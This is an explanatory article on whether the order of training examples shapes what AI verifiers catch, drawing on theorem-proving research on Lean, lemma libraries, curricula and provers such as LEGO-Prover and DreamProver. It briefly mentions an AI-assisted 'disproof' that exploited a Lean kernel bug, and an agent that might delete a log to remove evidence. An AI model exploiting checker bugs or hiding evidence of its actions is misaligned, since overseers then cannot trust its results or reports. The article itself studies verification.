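# Training order for AI verifiers and the evidence from theorem proving

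## Provers, verifiers and what training order means

An AI verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether another system's output is correct. The output may be a mathematical proof, an answer to a question, or the log of what an AI agent did with a user's files. Developers use verifiers to grade work that people lack the time to grade, and use the grades to train other models. Few experiments directly test whether the order of a verifier's training examples changes which errors it can later catch, and the question remains open. The better measurements come from automated theorem proving, a field that builds provers, which are systems that search for or write proofs.

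### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Proofs in journals are written in prose and leave out steps that an expert reader can supply. A formal proof is code that includes every step, written in a language with exact rules so that a program can check each one. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. The short proof below follows an example in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, by Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026). It shows that if a real number x is less than 1, then 1 − x is greater than 0.

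```
theorem gap_pos (x : ℝ) (hx : x < 1) : 0 < 1 - x := by
  rw [sub_pos]
  exact hx
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces x, and labels the assumption x < 1 as `hx`. The claim comes after the last single colon, and the proof starts after `by`. The first command rewrites the claim using `sub_pos`, the known fact that 0 < a − b holds exactly when b < a. With a = 1 and b = x, the claim becomes x < 1. This is the assumption `hx`, so the second command completes the proof.

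`sub_pos` is a lemma, a proved statement that people keep for use in later proofs. Once Lean accepts `gap_pos`, later proofs can also cite it as a lemma, in one step. The library is the stock of definitions and lemmas available when a new proof begins. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over two million lines of code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

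Lean's proof checker is a small, fixed program called the kernel, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the tools that help people write proofs can be faulty without doing harm, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it. The same is true when the prover is a language model, so the kernel's verdict on a given proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained or in what order.

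A kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after the bug report. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, according to the July release notes of Lean (2026). The September notes of Lean (2026) list three more such bugs that AI adversarial testing found. These are ordinary programming errors, and fixing the code removes them for every proof at once.

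A larger gap lies between the formal statement and what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The kernel would accept no proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that was not the one intended. The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's prose proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean counterpart and found that the two do not correspond. The formal theorem still holds, but the kernel's check does not cover the prose proof.

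### Where no proof checker applies

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked through about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena, but the three withdrawn papers, which had a sign error, came with none. Around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and so could not verify it. In one of these, on an algebra question open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary.

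The release therefore contained a great deal of prose, more than half of the total, that no kernel could judge. Checking final answers does not help much either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that many proofs have no final answer to compare, and that flawed reasoning can produce a correct answer. A person or a model therefore has to read the prose. OpenAI used both for its submissions to First Proof, an outside evaluation of AI-written proofs. It ran a back-and-forth between its prover and ChatGPT for verification and style, and people picked the best of a few attempts on some problems.

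Unlike a kernel's verdict, a learned verifier's verdict depends on its training. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with the same method for the same 500 updates, but on different data. One copy learned from PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human judgements on the steps of short solutions. Another learned from prose proofs that the team had labelled step by step with Lean's help. The team then tested the verifiers on 200 new proofs, counting a proof only if the verifier labelled every step correctly. The model without this training scored 48.2%, the PRM800K copy 60.3% and the Lean-labelled copy 74.7%. On ProcessBench, another test of error-finding, the PRM800K copy did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9 for the Lean-labelled copy. This is direct evidence about verifiers, but it shows the effect of which examples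 they saw and does not test the effect of order.

### How provers and verifiers learn

Supervised fine-tuning takes an existing model and a set of examples, each an input with a good output, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce those outputs. Reinforcement learning does without model answers. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their verifiers by reinforcement learning, with eight responses to each proof. For a proof that contains an error, the reward was

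r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

Here R_c is the share of sound steps that the verifier passes, R_i is the share of faulty steps that it flags, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 if not. On a proof with two faulty steps, a verifier that passes all the sound steps, flags one of the faulty ones and rejects the proof scores 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 = 0.65, while one that passes every step scores 0.

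Expert iteration is a loop in which a model attempts problems, trains on its successes and tries again. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) ran this loop on 1.78 million formal statements. An existing prover wrote 16 proofs for each statement, and Lean checked them all. The developers kept one accepted proof for each statement that had any and fine-tuned a base model on the collection. The new prover then made the next round of attempts, and the developers added its successes to the collection and fine-tuned the base model again. This method doesn't require anyone to write proofs by hand, but the model never learns from a problem that it cannot yet solve.

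### Sequence, selection and amount

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which training examples a model sees at each stage. In *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) divide it into a difficulty function, which scores each example, and a scheduler, which turns the scores into a plan. They write πₜ(x) for the expected contribution of example x to the model's update at stage t. This notation helps separate three things that are often called "order". Selection is which examples ever have a πₜ(x) above zero. Amount is how much an example, or a kind of example, contributes over the whole run. Sequence, the only one of the three that is order in the strict sense, is when those contributions happen, with the totals held fixed.

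*Beyond Repetition* (2025) isolates the effect of training order. It pairs ordinary paragraphs with simplified copies and trains language models on the simple text first, last or interleaved with the rest, keeping the content and the number of training steps the same. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the amount of each kind of text also changes. English web text falls from 50.3% of the mixture in the first phase of training to 36.4% in the second, and German rises from 7.2% to 15.3%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, begins to fall at the same point. A comparison with an unphased run would therefore mix the effects of order, amount and learning rate.

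Toborek and colleagues surveyed 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found that many of them pursue other goals, such as cleaning the data or filtering by subject. If noisy examples count as "difficult" and the schedule gives them little weight, a gain may come entirely from avoiding bad data rather than from the progression from easy to hard. The survey also found that some schedulers keep using every example once it has been introduced, while others drop each batch before starting the next. Both kinds can run from easy to hard, but the model is training on very different material by the end.

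Shuffling the data that a curriculum used and training again can separate the effect of order from the effect of selection. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Random Sampling* with three curricula for language-model pretraining in which performance had peaked early and then dropped. They took the data each model had seen up to its peak, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models beat a model trained on the full data in random order, which suggests that selection helped. The models trained in curriculum order did better still. None of the models was a verifier, and the comparison slightly favours order because the data was cut off at the point where the ordered run had done best.

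The evidence on verifiers has the same problem. Besides the 500-update models, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report a run of 1,582 updates, of which only the last 300 used the Lean-labelled proofs. It scored 78.7% on the 200 test proofs, four points above the shorter run. The staging may have helped, but the run was also three times as long and drew on other data, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of training order.

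### Four routes by which order can matter

Training order can affect what a prover can prove by changing which results are in its library. *Rtl2lean* (2026) writes a proof task as Γ ⊢ P, where P is the statement to derive and Γ is the context of assumptions, definitions and results already proved. A lemma proved early belongs to Γ for every later problem. A prover without `sub_pos` could in principle derive it from more basic facts each time, but the proofs would be longer and a search might run out of time. A prover's reach is the set of theorems it can prove within a fixed budget of time or computation, and a new lemma can extend that reach even if the prover's parameters never change.

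In expert iteration, the model learns only from its successes, so the problems it can solve now affect how well it handles harder ones later. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) tested this on artificial inequalities graded by difficulty. With retraining between rounds, the prover solved six level 6 problems without being given any proofs at that level to start from. A prover that made repeated attempts without retraining solved no level 6 problems. The experiment supports the value of learning from easier successes along the way, but it did not compare different planned orders of problems. A prover's failures also change during training. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a prover that learned to repair its failed proofs began to fail in different ways, so it needed new training examples that reflected those failures.

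Later training can also cause forgetting, which is a loss of performance on earlier material. Order can leave subtler traces too. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a language model on six datasets in turn, then on all six mixed together for another 30 passes. It used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the sixth. On synthetic data, the probe's accuracy was over 90% after the sequential training and still about 63%, well above chance, after the mixed training. The model therefore retained a trace of the original order, but the probe did not test for loss of skill, and this model was not a verifier either.

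Labels carry the effects of training order from one model to the next. Self-labelling means using the current verifier's judgements as training labels for the next version, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did in its last two rounds. Suppose the current verifier usually fails to notice when a proof by cases omits a case. The next version will then receive such proofs labelled "correct" and learn to pass them too. The result can be a blind spot, a kind of error that a verifier passes far more often than other errors of similar severity. This risk is much lower for a prover that trains on Lean's verdicts, because Lean's kernel does not learn from earlier rounds.

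### Why the best measurements come from provers

Theorem proving suits studies of training order because success is precisely defined. Researchers can train two provers on the same material in different orders, give them the same budget and count the theorems each proves. Lean checks the proofs automatically, so researchers can run millions of attempts, and a difference in the count reflects the provers rather than a grader's judgment.

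Prose proofs have no such grader. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, read a sample of their proofs without seeing the labels. It found an error in only 27 of the 47 proofs labelled "incorrect". Many of the others were sound mathematics whose Lean translation had failed. The team removed the worst categories, but in each of the two largest that remained, Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Its judgments can also be wrong. With labels this uncertain, a difference of a few points between two training orders would be hard to interpret.

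Conduct is even harder to verify. A safety reasoner is a model trained to judge, with reasons, whether a request, output or action breaks a safety rule. The rules are in ordinary language, and reasonable people apply them differently. If an agent deletes a log file, the record may not show whether it was clearing space or removing evidence, and no kernel can determine which.

Results about one kind of model may also not apply to another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. After the same 500 updates, it labelled 48.3% of the test proofs correctly, compared with 48.2% for the untrained model. Learning to solve problems had no measurable effect on its ability to check proofs, so a training order that helps a prover prove more theorems need not make a verifier better at finding errors.

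## How available lemmas change what a proof search can reach

A new lemma can shorten a proof, but it also gives the prover one more option at every step, and most lemmas in a large library are irrelevant to any given theorem. Whether adding lemmas helps the search depends on how much they shorten the proof and how many options they add.

### Shorter proofs against a wider search

Suppose a prover has b possible moves at each step and the shortest proof takes d steps. A prover that tries every sequence of moves goes through about b^d sequences to find it. Now add k lemmas, each of which is one more possible move, and suppose the shortest proof falls to d′ steps. The search then costs about (b + k)^d′, so the lemmas save work only if

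(b + k)^d′ < b^d

Taking the d′-th root of both sides and subtracting b gives the limit on the number of lemmas:

k < b^(d/d′) − b

Let b = 20, d = 12 and d′ = 6. Without lemmas, the search covers 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15, sequences. Adding lemmas shrinks the search only if there are fewer than 20^2 − 20 = 380 of them. Adding 100 lemmas reduces the number of sequences to 120^6, or about 3 × 10^12, more than a thousand times fewer. Adding 1,000 raises it to 1,020^6, or about 10^18, some 275 times more than with no lemmas.

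The limit depends heavily on how much the lemmas shorten the proof. It is 16 lemmas if they shorten the proof to 10 steps, and 7,980 if they shorten it to 4. If none of them helps, the proof stays at 12 steps, and adding 100 lemmas makes the search about two billion times larger.

The formula leaves out the search needed to prove the lemmas. Suppose a single lemma replaces seven steps of the 12-step proof with one. Proving the lemma first means searching about 20^7 sequences, or 1.3 billion, and proving the theorem with it means searching another 21^6, or 86 million. Searching for the theorem's proof directly would involve about three million times as many sequences. The written proof is one step longer, with seven steps for the lemma and six for the theorem. The search is smaller because it is done in two stages, which requires knowing which lemma to aim for.

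Real provers rank moves, skip lemmas whose form doesn't fit the goal, and often search with only a small selection from the library, instead of trying every sequence. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. It also describes provers rather than verifiers. A verifier already has a proof to read, so it doesn't have to search through b^d sequences to find one. Lemmas could help it fill in any steps that the writer skipped, but this is an extrapolation from provers.

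### What proofs look like without lemmas

Logicians call the rule that permits lemmas "cut". It lets you prove a goal by proving A, then proving the goal with A as an assumption. Gerhard Gentzen gave a procedure, cut elimination, that removes every cut from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Every theorem of that logic can therefore be proved without lemmas, but the proof may be enormously longer. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov with first showing how large the difference can be.

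Buss's version of their argument uses a property of whole numbers and two starting facts: 0 has the property, and whenever x has it, so does x + 1. The goal is to show that some large number N has it. Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the second fact N times. A lemma about larger jumps can shorten the proof. Let J(x) mean that whenever y has the property, so does y + 2^x. J(0) is the second starting fact. If J(x) holds, so does J(x + 1), because two jumps of 2^x make one jump of 2^(x+1). Using this argument 16 times is enough to reach 65,536, which would otherwise take 65,536 steps.

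The same trick works on J itself, and each further level adds another exponential. The numbers within reach grow as 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. The height of the proof grows only in proportion to the number of levels, while a proof without these lemmas needs at least N steps. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states the general result that no elementary function bounds the size of the smallest cut-free proofs. The growth therefore eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height, since those towers are elementary. Buss also shows that the tower can be almost as high as the lemmas are deep. Depth measures how far a statement nests terms such as "for all" and "if", so the largest savings need complicated lemmas.

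The philosopher George Boolos thought this was a reason to prefer systems of logic that keep the cut rule. In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), he objected that systems without it have no way to appeal to conclusions already established. *Explosion and Cut Required*, an online discussion post, quotes a passage saying that "sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on" in such systems.

Statman and Orevkov built their examples to be extreme, but proofs in working libraries also depend on reuse. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (Wernhard, 2026) gives the example of `peano3`, a theorem in the library of Metamath, another formal language. Its proof has 3,647 steps if each repeated part appears only once, and about 2.5 × 10^22 if every repetition appears in full.

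Some lemmas make a proof longer. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared the sizes of Lean proofs with and without their intermediate claims. In Mathlib, 13% of proofs were larger with the claims. In 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, 40% were. Aryal also calculated how much each proof could shrink if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of that reduction and OpenAI's achieved 31%. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures were 86% and 55%. These measurements cover only finished proofs, so they can't show whether a claim helped the prover find the proof. A claim used only once may lengthen the proof but still have greatly reduced the search needed to find it, as in the seven-step example.

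### How many lemmas help

Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) ran an early large test in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, using provers from before the era of language models. They worked with the Flyspeck library, a formal development for the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. The library's human authors had named 23,323 theorems. Kaliszyk and Urban also recorded the intermediate statements inside the proofs, which gave them 1,067,107 candidate lemmas after removing duplicates. They ranked the candidates in several ways, added the best to the named theorems, and ran the provers on 1,796 theorems with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt.

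| Lemmas added | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 517 | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 27.9% |
| 5,000 | 502 | 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 601 | 33.5% |
| 20,000 | 638 | 35.5% |
| 60,000 | 661 | 36.8% |
| All (about 1.07 million) | 378 | 21.0% |

The provers never searched with all sixty thousand lemmas. For each theorem, a machine-learning program first picked the facts that looked most relevant, typically between 32 and 512, and the prover worked from those. The k in the formula corresponds to the number of facts picked, so the limit of 380 in the worked example applies to that number, not to the size of the library. A larger library does make the selection harder. Kaliszyk and Urban point out that if a library contains many variants of one statement, the program may pick several of them and leave out a different fact that the proof needs.

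The full set of lemmas still led to 26 proofs that no smaller set produced, so the drop to 21.0% hides some gains. The comparison is also uneven because each row pools the theorems proved under different settings, and the last row, which had no ranking method to vary, may reflect fewer attempts.

In *Lemmas*, Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023) chose lemmas separately for each problem. They used 312 problems in condensed detachment, a small system of logic in which every step combines "if P then Q" with P to get Q. A prover called SGCD generated candidate lemmas, and a model trained on SGCD's successful proofs picked the 200 that looked most useful. With these lemmas and a 100-second limit, Vampire, one of the strongest general provers, solved 257 problems instead of 224. leanCoP, a small prover that can't reuse its own intermediate results, solved 103 instead of 71. E, another strong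 prover, improved only from 264 to 266, and with a 30-minute limit it fell from 281 to 275.

Rawson and colleagues then varied the number of lemmas. Vampire solved 227 problems without any, 226 with 10 lemmas, 242 with 25 and 258 with 100. It still solved 258 with 500, so the wider search did no visible harm up to that point. However, the model learned from proofs of the same 312 problems, so lemmas picked for unfamiliar problems might help less.

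Wernhard tested provers on 1,374 theorems of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") from Metamath's library. Each prover received the same lemmas for every problem and had a time limit of an hour. The table gives the number of theorems proved.

| Lemmas added | Vampire | E | Prover9 | leanCoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 906 | 289 | 90 |
| 100, first set | 1,290 | 893 | 353 | 527 |
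| 100, second set | 1,284 | 873 | 359 | 410 |
| 200 | 1,250 | 936 | 378 | 505 |
| 1,000, first set | 1,180 | 865 | 376 | 557 |
| 1,000, second set | 1,179 | 999 | 438 | 607 |
| 4,000 | 1,091 | 969 | 387 | 601 |
| 12,000 | 1,064 | 935 | 297 | 609 |

Vampire gained a lot from 100 lemmas and less from larger sets, as the formula predicts. leanCoP did best with the largest set. A supplied lemma often saves Vampire less work because Vampire produces its own lemmas as it runs, whereas leanCoP, without the lemma, would have to prove the same fact again each time it needed it.

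The sets differ in content as well as size, because Wernhard drew them from different collections of proofs. Content clearly matters, since E proved 865 theorems with one set of 1,000 lemmas and 999 with the other. Some of the gains are also easy, because the theorem is identical to a supplied lemma or a special case of one. This is true of 254 of the 1,374 theorems with the largest set and 62 with the first set of 100. Such overlap could account for much of leanCoP's score with 12,000 lemmas, but not for Vampire's gain of 267 theorems with 100.

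### Choosing lemmas before their uses are known

To rank lemmas, a program needs some measure of their value. One of Kaliszyk and Urban's measures is

Q = U × D / S

where U counts how often later proofs use the lemma, directly or indirectly, D counts the facts that go into deriving it, and S is the length of the statement. A short statement that is hard to derive and widely used scores well. Wernhard instead merges a large collection of proofs so that each repeated part appears once, and then calculates how much longer the collection would be without that sharing. A part with s steps that appears r times saves (r − 1) × s steps, so a five-step part that appears four times saves 15. The statements proved by the parts with the largest savings become the lemmas. Peano, a system that practises on algebra exercises, also turns repeated patterns in its solutions into reusable steps.

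Both measures depend on proofs that already exist, which makes it easy to overstate the benefit of a lemma. Kaliszyk and Urban tested this on 1,954 theorems from the core library of the HOL Light proof assistant. Without lemmas mined from existing proofs, their 14 best methods together proved 63.1% of the theorems. The share rose to 76.5% when the provers could use mined lemmas, including those from the human proof of the theorem they were trying to prove. When Kaliszyk and Urban excluded lemmas from that proof, the share was 66.2%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from lemmas that nobody would have had when work on the theorem began.

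The 66.2% and the Flyspeck results both involve some hindsight, because the ranking used proofs that came later in the library. Kaliszyk and Urban therefore ran a stricter test on every tenth theorem of the core library, ranking lemmas only by the proofs that came before that theorem. The share proved rose from 61.7% to 64.8%, a smaller but more realistic gain.

They also measured how much a prover could gain by proving the right lemmas first. The prover could use a lemma from the human proof of its target only if it first proved that lemma from the named theorems. With one ranking method, the share of theorems proved rose from 54.5% to 61.4%. It reached 63.8% when the prover could use one such lemma to prove another, in chains of up to three. The prover proved these additional theorems by working in a better order, although human proofs had supplied the intermediate goals. Newer provers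 such as LEGO-Prover and DreamProver build their own lemma libraries.

Well-chosen lemmas can also help a prover solve a problem that has been hard for other methods. In LCL073-1, the task is to prove that a complicated axiom implies a basic law of logic: if a implies b, then if b implies c, a implies c. The logician Carew Meredith proved it by hand in the early 1950s. The only earlier computer proof came in 2000, when Larry Wos ran a prover many times and carried results from one run to the next. Rawson and colleagues had SGCD generate 98,198 lemmas, ranked them by five simple features without any machine learning, and gave the top 2,900 back to SGCD. It then found a proof in 20 seconds, and the whole process took about 270 seconds.

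The proof has 46 distinct steps, or 3,276 if repeated parts are written out each time. Twelve of the 46 intermediate results were among the 2,900 lemmas. SGCD replaced the early stages of its search with the lemmas instead of adding them to its usual options, so they created less extra work than the formula implies. But the success was fragile. It depended on supplying roughly 3,000 lemmas, and Rawson and colleagues could not see why some settings worked and others failed.

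### Two orders of the same lemmas

Even with a fixed set of lemmas, the order in which they entered the library can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, ACL2, a prover that engineers use to check programs and hardware, by default stores each equation a user proves as a rewrite rule, which replaces anything that matches the left side with the right side. According to ACL2's introduction to these rules, the program tries them from newest to oldest and applies the first that fits.

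Manolios (2013), in *Reasoning About Programs*, includes these two rules in a worked example:

- Rule A: g(x, y) = h(y)
- Rule B: g(x, y) = h(x)

Suppose a user has proved both and then switched off the definitions of g and h, so that ACL2 has only the two rules to work with. Both rules fit any expression of the form g(x, y), so the older one never gets a chance. The result depends on which came first:

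| Order of proof | Goal: g(a, b) = h(b) | Goal: g(a, b) = h(a) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | becomes h(a) = h(b) and gets stuck | becomes h(a) = h(a), proved |
| B, then A | becomes h(b) = h(b), proved | becomes h(b) = h(a) and gets stuck |

Both goals follow from the two rules, whatever their order. The rules imply that h gives the same value for every input, so even the equations where ACL2 gets stuck are true. But ACL2 applies rules only from left to right, and neither rule has h on its left side. It fails to prove a different goal under each order, so neither order is better overall. In Manolios's full example, which has four rules and a longer goal, ACL2 makes five replacements and gets stuck at h(a) = h(b). Using the older rule for the last replacement would have completed the proof.

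A new rule can hinder a proof search even when it follows from a rule already in the library. In ACL2's *Overview of the Proof of a Trivial Consequence*, a user proves a special case of an existing rule. ACL2 warns that the older rule is more general, but that the new one may still take effect because ACL2 tries it first. Other combinations fail in either order. Manolios describes two rules about joining lists, one that moves brackets to the right and one that moves them back to the left. With both in the library, ACL2 can keep applying them alternately until the user interrupts it. This loop doesn't lead ACL2 to prove anything false, but it prevents ACL2 from finishing the proof.

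The file *top.lisp* loads as many of ACL2's shared libraries as possible, but Davis and Smith advise in the file against using it for normal proof work. They warn that the collection is very large and that rules from different libraries are likely to conflict, for example by sending the prover into loops. An ACL2 user can repair a bad order by switching off the newer rule so that the older one applies again. A trained verifier has no list of rules to edit in this way, so ACL2's behaviour is not evidence that the latest examples in a verifier's training take priority over earlier ones.

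## Lemma libraries that provers build for themselves

A prover can also collect its own lemmas. It attempts a theorem, stores the intermediate results it proved, and can use them in the next attempt. The order in which it attempts theorems can affect the library, because what it can prove at each point depends on what it has already stored.

### How early additions shape later ones

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes a prover that starts from the axioms of a simple logic. Each move either puts an axiom on a stack or combines two entries already on it. When the prover finds a theorem that is general and hard to prove again from scratch, it adds the theorem to its list of moves.

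The process can be written as

Lₜ = U(Lₜ₋₁, xₜ, yₜ)

where xₜ is the theorem at step t, yₜ is the prover's attempt at it, and U is the rule that turns the old library Lₜ₋₁ into the new one. The old library matters twice, because the prover adds to it and also uses it to make the attempt.

The order in which a prover tries theorems matters less if it keeps everything it proves and retries its failures. Suppose theorem P is easy and its proof yields a lemma p. The prover can't prove theorem Q without p, and the proof of Q yields a lemma q. If it tries P first, it ends up with both lemmas. If it tries Q first, it fails, then proves P and has only p. A second pass over both theorems would then add q, leaving it with the same lemmas as in the first case.

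Gromov and Evdokimov (2026), in *Direct cognition problem*, prove a general version of this. If the number of possible inferences is finite, every proved statement remains available, and the program eventually makes every inference whose premises it has, then it reaches the same full set of consequences whatever order it makes them in. Real provers don't meet these conditions. They run out of time, and they drop lemmas because a large library makes each search harder. If a later result can be proved only with a dropped lemma, the prover loses that result too, unless it finds the lemma again.

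Much depends on how often a system revisits old problems. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) points out that most models of library learning re-solve every task to evaluate each candidate library. People rarely meet the same task twice, so they have to build on whatever they learned first.

### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

In *LEGO-Prover*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to build a large library of this kind. Their system starts each problem from an informal proof and writes a formal proof in Isabelle, a language with its own proof checker. ChatGPT breaks the informal proof into steps and lists lemmas that might help. The system retrieves similar lemmas from its library, and ChatGPT uses them to write the formal proof. Any lemma that Isabelle accepts goes into the library.

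A second component, the evolver, runs at the same time. It tries to prove the lemmas on ChatGPT's lists and rewrites stored lemmas into more general or more complex forms. One chain of lemmas began with a 1988 Olympiad problem about the fraction (a² + b²)/(ab + 1). The evolver proved a helper lemma for it, made a version with a variable in place of the 1, and produced the general fact that whole numbers can be divided with a remainder. It then used that fact in a new proof of the helper lemma. Starting from other problems would have produced different chains, but the evolver limits the advantage of early lemmas by picking lemmas to rewrite from those it has rewritten least.

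The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. About 11% came directly from proof attempts, 38% from the requested lemmas and 51% from rewriting. Wang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems in two halves, with 100 attempts per problem. It solved 57.0% of one half and 50.0% of the other, while the best earlier system had solved 48.0% and 45.5%. When the system used informal proofs written by people, removing the library lowered the share solved in the first half from 55.3% to 50.4%. The gap widened from 3.3 points after 50 attempts to 4.9 after 100, which they took as a sign that the library became more useful as it grew.

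Wang and colleagues also inspected 135 successful proofs by hand and found that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them. About half of those proofs used a retrieved lemma directly, and in the rest ChatGPT wrote a new lemma modelled on a retrieved one. So the system did use its library, but a lemma written for one problem and used only there is no different from an ordinary step in that problem's proof.

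Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, therefore counted how many lemmas served more than one proof. They ran LEGO-Prover with five language models. The successful proofs cited 346 retrieved lemmas by name, and only four of those lemmas appeared in more than one proof. The logs from the original ChatGPT runs showed the same pattern. Many lemmas were too narrow to be useful elsewhere. One states that

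(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)… = 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n)

where the left side has n factors. With n = 2, for example, both sides equal 65. The lemma fits the problem that prompted it and very little else.

A lemma might still help as a rough model for a different proof. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of each lemma's text reappeared, in order, in the proofs. At one level of overlap, 30–40% of solved problems still had a proof resembling a retrieved lemma, but no lemma resembled the proofs of more than one problem.

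### Gains at equal compute

Extra compute was another explanation for the library's apparent benefit. Wang and colleagues had compared systems by the number of proof attempts, which leaves out the evolver's work. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that LEGO-Prover used 6 to 14 times as much compute per attempt as Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library. They then cut LEGO-Prover's attempts until the two systems used about the same amount of compute. The table gives the share of miniF2F test problems solved. The first three rows come from random samples of 10% or 20% of the problems, and the last two from the full test set.

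| Language model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

Giving LEGO-Prover fewer attempts might stop it before its library becomes useful, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, until it had used as much compute as the full LEGO-Prover. Draft-Sketch-Prove then generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover, although they couldn't afford the full comparison with o3-mini. The exception was Llama 3.1, with which Draft-Sketch-Prove still trailed, but the extra compute closed more than half of the gap.

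To explain the rest of that gap, they ran LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 again but stopped it from sharing lemmas between problems. It solved 30.9% of the problems, compared with 29.0% with sharing, a difference within the noise. If lemmas from one problem don't help with any other, the order of the problems can't affect the results through the library. But the test covered only one prover with one language model.

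Reuse doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The same study examined AgentOptimizer, which writes Python functions to solve mathematical word problems. AgentOptimizer did reuse its functions, but with GPT-4o it solved 64.2% of a set of geometry problems, while a baseline without a library solved 66.3% at about a ninth of the cost.

Lemmas can be more useful when a prover shares them within a single proof. *LEAP* (2026) tested a prover that splits a theorem into a network of smaller goals and makes a lemma proposed for one goal available to the others. Without this sharing, the prover solved 73.3% of problems instead of 83.3% on the easier of two Olympiad-style sets, and 40.0% instead of 56.7% on the harder one. The order of work can matter here too, since a lemma proposed early can help with later goals, though it only has to be useful for one theorem.

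*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for lemmas with wider uses by starting from Mathlib, Lean's main library, instead of from proof attempts. A language model reads a Mathlib file and proposes facts that mathematicians take for granted but that seem to be missing. The system then filters out statements that a model judges false, repairs the code and attempts proofs. It produced 4,028 well-formed statements and proved 1,506 of them, and Mathlib has accepted a small selection. These lemmas depend on which files the model read, so the order of a prover's practice problems does not affect them.

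### DreamProver's smaller library

In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make lemmas learned from practice more general. The system starts with an empty library and about 100 training problems from one area of mathematics, then alternates between proving and revising the library. Co-author Xujie Si had also worked on the re-examination of LEGO-Prover.

In the proving phase, a language model attempts each theorem with the current library. If it succeeds, the system saves the theorem as material for new lemmas. If it fails, the model sketches a proof, and the system turns the gaps in the sketch into separate theorems. The model attempts these in the same way, and the system splits them further if necessary, up to three levels deep.

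In the revision phase, the language model first writes a short description of each saved theorem. A clustering program then groups theorems with similar descriptions. For each group, the model proposes more general lemmas that could help prove the theorems in it. This abstraction step is meant to replace many narrow results with a few broad ones. The system discards proposed lemmas whose logical structure differs too much from that of the theorems in their group, as well as those that nearly duplicate lemmas already in the library. It adds the rest only if it can prove them in Lean.

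The system also removes the least-used lemmas when the library is full. This keeps the library under 100 lemmas, so all of them fit in every prompt. Pruning makes the library easier to use, but it could remove a lemma that is mainly useful for theorems the prover can't yet prove.

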